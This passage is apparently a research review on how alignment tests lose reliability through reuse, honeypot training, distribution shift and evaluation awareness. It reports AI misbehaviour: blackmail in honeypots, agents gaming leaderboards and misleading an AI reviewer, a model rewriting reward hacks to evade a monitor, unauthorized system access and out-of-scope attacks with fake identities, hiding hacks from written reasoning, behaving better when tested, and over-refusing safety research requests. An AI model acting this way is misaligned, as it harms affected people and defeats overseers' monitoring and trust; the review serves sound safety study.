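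Anthropic tried both approaches in models it released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only ones it trained on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods, scored 0% on the blackmail-type tests. Anthropic had also improved other parts of its training by then, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are more convincing because they used the same model with different datasets.

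Haiku 4.5 behaved nearly perfectly in the three extreme scenarios in its system card, but this is also weaker evidence than it looked, because the model had been trained on similar scenarios.

New scenarios can still reveal other problems. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues followed up the blackmail work and found four more failures in high-stakes simulations. AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached whistleblowers. These case studies cannot give a general failure rate, but they show that a few honeypots leave much untested.

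### Optimizing several benchmarks at once

Chen and colleagues reported more encouraging results in August 2026. Their AI agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to repair ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five could read.

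The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test items, and they were not allowed to train on any benchmark data. The overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. For jailbreaks, the harmful requests were reworded, placed inside a role-play, or followed by a specially designed string of text. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

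For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. If each repair were as likely to do harm as good outside the optimized benchmarks, ten successes out of ten would happen about one time in 1,000. This is good evidence of some real improvement, but it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best result on the unseen benchmark for further tests. Because that choice made the benchmark part of the selection process, they used Petri, the automated auditing tool, as the final check. The chosen methods reduced the target behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

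The leaderboard scores are less reliable. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upwards. If all 150 methods had been equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the winner would have looked about five points better than it was. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality.

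The bias also affects the comparison with human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. Some of that lead may come from adapting to the benchmarks and selecting lucky scores, which the human researchers could not do.

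When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. A method that must work on several differently constructed benchmarks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Separate scores on several benchmarks do reveal more about the test items than a single score does, which by itself might increase overfitting. But here, testing a wider range of situations seems to have mattered more than limiting the feedback.

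There was also no clear sign that a longer search made the repairs worse. Petri results improved as the benchmark scores rose. But agents in later rounds could build on everything that had worked before, so their better ideas may have hidden any harm from the extra rounds.

The agents' fairly conventional methods may have helped limit overfitting. For agreement with false beliefs, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers that did not give in to the user. For power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Such methods have short descriptions, which limits how much they can overfit, although the agents' methods became more complicated over time.

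#### Cheating by the agents

An AI monitor checked 1,601 attempts for cheating. A second review confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve the code. Some attempts fell into more than one category.

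Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% figure includes only cheating the monitor could detect.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to address all ten failures together in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Petri had been the outside check in the main study, but here the agent optimized for it, so the 65% has the same upward bias as the leaderboard scores and would need confirmation from another test.

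#### Why the results differ from the honeypot repairs

The agents' repairs carried over to new tests while the honeypot training did not, probably in part because the agents could not copy test scenarios and had to improve on several benchmarks at once.

But the outside checks also differed. Chen and colleagues' unseen benchmark measured the same failure that the agents were repairing, such as deception, whereas Anthropic's audit covered many kinds of misbehaviour. A repair could reduce deception on every available benchmark without reducing the other kinds of misbehaviour in that audit. The two projects also used models of very different ability, so comparing their success rates directly would not mean much.

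### Keeping some tests out of the repair process

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company tried to avoid overfitting when it trained Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic divides its evidence much as machine-learning researchers divide their data.

| Layer | What it contains | How Anthropic uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Audits, and monitoring of training and real use | To discover problems, but not to train the model or compare possible fixes |
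| Validation | A simple, fixed test that recreates a discovered problem | To compare possible fixes |
| Training | Data that differ from both of the other layers | To carry out the fix |

Anthropic found that a model was refusing too many requests about AI safety research. Its engineers traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets, which made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Anthropic did not try to fix some other problems, including one involving whistleblowing, because it had not investigated their causes well enough to fix them in a principled way.

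It also did not build copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training. This was stricter than its approach to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that a developer can overfit to a test without training on it. Frequent attempts to improve the results can have a similar effect if each fix leaves the engineers many choices. Anthropic judged this risk to be low for Mythos Preview.

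The separation helps, but the test layer is not a sealed holdout. When an audit uncovers a problem, the engineers learn what went wrong, which is much more than a pass or fail result would tell them. Monitoring real use partly makes up for this by constantly supplying new situations. To calculate the remaining wear on the audits, one would need to know how many times Anthropic repeated this cycle and what its engineers learned each time.

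A safety test that developers have never trained against can still miss problems. The most worrying behaviour in the early trials of Mythos Preview appeared when Anthropic staff used it for complex work, not in the evaluation suite. In response, Anthropic added training exercises that penalized the model for actions such as giving itself extra permissions or making destructive changes to get round an obstacle. It did not test these exercises against any evaluation while developing them, and they did not copy the situations in which staff had seen the problems. If later versions behaved better in those situations, the model must have generalized from the different situations in the exercises.

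#### One attempt against fifty

Another experiment in the same document gives a more direct idea of what repeated feedback can do, although it tested a monitor, not a model. The monitor looks for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect.

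Mythos Preview lowered the detection rates with one attempt, but none of the hacks had a rate below the level at which Anthropic would have treated them as a severe issue. It then had up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. After this, the rates for about 40% of the hacks were below that level.

The experiment changed both the number of attempts and the amount of feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. It was also deliberately adversarial, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against this monitor. But a monitor that held up against a single attempt missed two in five hacks once the attacker could learn from its responses.

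#### Later risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, still relied heavily on tests. Anthropic considered it "somewhat unlikely" that its training methods had produced severe, widespread misalignment without its knowledge, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment. Taking all its arguments together, it judged such misalignment "very unlikely". Wear in the alignment tests would therefore weaken an important part of Anthropic's case.

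Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not verify how developers had used each test. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but the published version contains no redactions.

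Events outside the planned tests also affected Anthropic's view of the risk. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after an outside evaluator's test environment accidentally gave them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

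Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason. These incidents show that known problems persisted in models that had been through Anthropic's safety training, but they don't measure how much the older tests had worn out.

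### When training penalizes the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. This check becomes less reliable if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent.

Anthropic did this by accident while training Mythos Preview. In about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, the program that calculated the reward could see the model's written reasoning. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics exercises. It also occurred during the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 had listed "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk" among its claims. (Goodhart's Law is the idea that a measure stops being reliable once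 people try to optimize it.)

Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. In one test of whether a model can carry out a secret task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time when using long written reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. The error may have contributed to the increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models.

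Google measured the effect of a similar mistake, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the training run and uses it to explain why Google avoids such penalties. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

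If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning and left out 11. Of the 126, it would have mentioned 80 and left out 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a fall of about a tenth, even though the total had risen. A simple search for suspicious words would have been even more misleading.

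In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change, not training in general. Both were training runs, so they show what happens when a penalty acts directly on a model, not when engineers choose between finished models. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google could detect the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning that the penalty had affected.

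## What can a clean result hide that reuse statistics cannot measure?

All the limits for reused tests assume that the items are independent draws from the situations that matter, that the test affects the model only through counted feedback, and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. An image classifier in a Kaggle competition comes close to meeting these conditions, but a chatbot in a safety test may meet none of them. It can then pass any number of new items of the same kind and still fail in use.

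### When the test samples the wrong situations

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations that a test samples and those that the model meets in use. Write *q* for the failure rate in use, and keep *p* for the rate in the population behind the test and $\hat p$ for the rate on the test items. Then

$$|\hat p-q|\;\le\;|\hat p-p|+|p-q|.$$

Methods that protect a holdout, such as added noise and one-bit answers, limit the first term on the right. The second term depends on which situations the designers chose to sample. Writing more items doesn't change it, and it would remain unknown even if the holdout never wore out.

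A small change in a model's instructions can make this term large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

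Suppose 99% of a test's items had the explicit instructions, but only half of real assignments did. The failure rate would be about 0.5% in the test population and 6.2% in use. Adding more items of the same kind would only measure the 0.5% more precisely.

A developer who knows how the two mixtures differ can carry a limit over from one to the other. Let $f_i$ be the failure rate in situations of kind *i*, $t_i$ the share of such situations in the test population, and $u_i$ their share in use. If no kind is more than *w* times as common in use as in the test population, then

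$$q=\sum_i u_i f_i\;\le\; w\sum_i t_i f_i = wp.$$

With a *w* of 10, a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. If the test leaves out some kind of situation, no value of *w* is large enough, and the calculation gives no limit. The calculation also assumes that, within each kind of situation, the model fails as often in use as in the test.

OpenAI's test for out-of-scope attacks covered a much narrower range of situations than AISI's. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It did not write training exercises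 to target the test, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain Astra's zero rate. But the test has only two planted services. OpenAI warns that the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and Astra did not do so in AISI's simulations.

Developers also choose items for their difficulty, which can distort comparisons between models. OpenAI builds some benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attackers instructed to get past earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 4% of all prompts, independently of each other. On a test containing only prompts that the old model failed, the old model fails 100% of the time and the new model 4%, although they are equally safe. Half of OpenAI's jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which guards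 against overfitting the new model to the attacks but not against choosing prompts on which the old model was bound to do badly.

Two kinds of test gave very different results for Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in the model, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In August, AISI published the results of a hacking exercise with real internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The automated assessment may still have been accurate for its own scenarios. The rate of 9 in 43 isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because few users give a model a hacking challenge with its safeguards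 off.

The most direct way to reduce distribution shift is to take test items from actual use. OpenAI collected 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write it. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The difference is probably not due to chance, but other errors are harder to measure. Staff coding tasks differ from customers' work, and another AI model simulated the tools. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor was half as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, almost the whole improvement would disappear.

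### When the test reaches the model by another route

Counting the possible feedback histories gives a valid limit only if the count covers every way the test items can influence the model. A model with a search tool can get information about a test that no feedback log records. For example, BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and some of its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

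Anthropic keeps public test sets out of its models' training text by searching for *canary strings*, unique sequences of characters that mark a document for removal. The search catches copies that include the string, but it would miss a news article that retells a test's blackmail scenario in other words.

Older models are a less obvious way for adaptation to a test to reach a new model. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning, and the effects may have reached Mythos Preview. Similarly, if a developer fixed an old model's failures on a safety test and then trained a new model on the old model's transcripts, the new model might inherit some of the adaptation. A count of test uses that began with the new model's first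 run would not include those earlier rounds.

### When the model recognizes the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will also behave well on any fresh item it recognizes as a test, so a sealed holdout does not solve this problem. When a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose items the model saw during training.

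Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness. When Apollo tested Astra in 2026, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of the samples at maximum effort.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside its models. An AI investigator with access to readouts of a model's internal states reviews the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and three other models from the Mythos 5.2 system card.

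| Test | Sign of awareness | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | Written reasoning | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27.7% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 41.1% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| | | Various models, in the original conversations | 0.76% |
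| Anthropic's automated audit | Internal readouts linked to a choice | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| | | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| | | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The rates are comparable only within each test. The 0.76% comes from real work, so those models were wrong to suspect a test.

A clean result can leave doubt even when the sample is very large. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. If those 20,000 runs were independent draws from real use, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and the testing had lasted only three days.

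A simple calculation shows when awareness does the most damage. Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of the test items, never fails on those, and fails on the others as often as in use. Then *p* = (1 − *r*)*q*, so

$$q=\frac{p}{1-r}.$$

A limit of 0.3% doubles to 0.6% if the model recognizes half the items, and rises to 30% if it recognizes 99% of them. The rates in the table would therefore be a modest problem if models recognized items at random and always gave some sign of it. But an unusually tempting chance to misbehave helps make a scenario look staged, so models may be most likely to recognize the items that a badly behaved model would otherwise fail.

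A model can also recognize a test without writing that down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Petri's questioning model often rolls a conversation back and tries again when the tested model shows that it suspects a test, but it can't react to suspicion the tested model doesn't reveal. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

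How often a model recognizes a test does not tell us how recognition changes its behaviour. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card estimates neither the direction nor the size of this effect. The direction matters because a model could become more careful in a test or, if it thinks nothing real is at stake, less careful. During AISI's cybersecurity simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and AISI doesn't know how much this influenced Astra's attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence about real use. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

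The effect is easier to measure when the experimenter controls what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which models had a tempting chance to cheat on a task, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If the ratio for Fable 5.2 held more widely, its failure rate on tests it recognized would be about a fifth of its rate elsewhere.

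This result is tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice chose the added line because it had been especially revealing in earlier experiments. Fable 5.2's other results fit the same pattern. Across a set of such temptations, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Much of its improvement may therefore be limited to situations that look like traps.

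The results from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks are more reassuring. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When an AI judge tried to pick the real conversation from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

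### Does a fix repair the model or only help it pass?

Changing a model to fix a failed test can produce a model that passes for the wrong reason. In 2025, an alignment researcher argued that much depends on how a developer responds to the failure. In the researcher's example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

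Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. So half of the 18 models that pass are aligned. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one using another idea chosen at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer has to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

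Now suppose the developer also penalises the model during training for failing the test. One assumption is that any misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned one that passes. Training can then remove the penalty by making the fault undetectable, so the chance that the model is aligned probably stays near 10%. The 50% is calculated from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would work.

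Someone looking for a French speaker could likewise ask strangers to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed would probably speak French. But if the searcher put up a poster offering a prize for translating that sentence, people who spoke no French would look up the answer.

#### Objections to the argument

The 50% figure holds only if the ideas succeed or fail independently. Critics pointed out that alignment might be easy enough for many ideas to work, or so hard that almost none do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case, so the chance that the passing model is aligned drops to 18%. If the first pass comes on the tenth try, the chance is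 below 1%, because nine failures in a row suggest that none of the ideas work. The researcher accepted that the argument matters only when some ideas work and others do not, but expected some to fail even if alignment is easy, so that testing would still help.

Selection is also weak when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven independent tests of that quality would raise the chance to about 56%. But a model that recognizes tests could pass all seven for that reason, and the passes would then add much less evidence.

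Real developers use earlier scores to choose the next idea, rather than choosing at random, and they usually try to get the best score they can. This makes selection more like training. The argument is that people can overfit a validation set this way, but that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the test. The results from Kaggle and ImageNet support this for scores on fresh items of the same kind. They are weaker evidence about hidden misalignment, because fresh test items might not expose a model that had learned to recognize the test, whereas fresh photographs would expose an overfitted classifier.

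Another critic rejected the sharp distinction between selection and training, since both affect which models the developer ends up with. On this view, the two should be compared by how each changes the chance that a model is aligned and the chance that a misaligned one passes, given how many times the developer can retrain. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that researchers could study ways to remove misalignment by repeatedly changing a model, or even training it, in response to a detector's results. This would be more useful the more robust the detector was. A reader objected that it would probably result in misalignment that the detector could no longer find.

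#### How many fixes are real repairs?

Both sides of this disagreement can be right about different kinds of fixes. The following calculation, which does not come from a published source, extends the argument to a developer who makes both kinds. It starts with the same 100 models, but the developer now keeps the ones that fail and fixes them until they pass.

Of these, 81 are misaligned. Let *s* be the share of the 81 that the fixes truly repair. The others are still misaligned but have learned to pass. The one aligned model that failed is still aligned after its fix, and the 9 misaligned models that passed from the start are unchanged. All 100 models now pass, and the share that is aligned is

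$$(10+81s)\%.$$

The last column of the table adds a second test with the same accuracy as the first, but different enough that learning to pass the first does not help a model pass the second.

| Share of fixes that are real repairs, *s* | Aligned among models that pass the first test | Aligned among models that also pass the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1/2 | about 50% | about 90% |
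| 3/4 | about 71% | about 96% |
| 1 | 91% | about 99% |

Fixing a model is therefore about as good as discarding it when half the fixes are real repairs, and better when more than half are. Fixing may also cost less than training another model from the beginning.

The number of rounds does not appear in the formula. Suppose each round repairs a failing model with probability *a*, hides its fault with probability *h*, and otherwise leaves it failing. Then

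$$s=\frac{a}{a+h}.$$

If *a* and *h* are both 10%, a model passes after five rounds on average, and half the fixes are real repairs. If both are 1%, it takes 50 rounds, but half the fixes are still real repairs. More rounds would make the result less trustworthy if the balance between *a* and *h* shifted over time, for example because engineers tried their most promising repairs first and narrower ones later.

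The share *s* probably varies widely between kinds of fix. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, it was presumably lower for the imitation honeypots than for the advice conversations. The calculation also treats a model as either aligned or not, but training on imitation honeypots may repair one narrow fault and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

A developer could estimate *s* by running the second test on a large number of repaired models. With the accuracy assumed here, the share that passes would be 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share that is aligned. If half the repaired models passed, about half would be aligned, and *s* would be about one half. A developer with a single model gets only one pass or fail from the second test, and so must estimate *s* from experience with similar fixes to other models.
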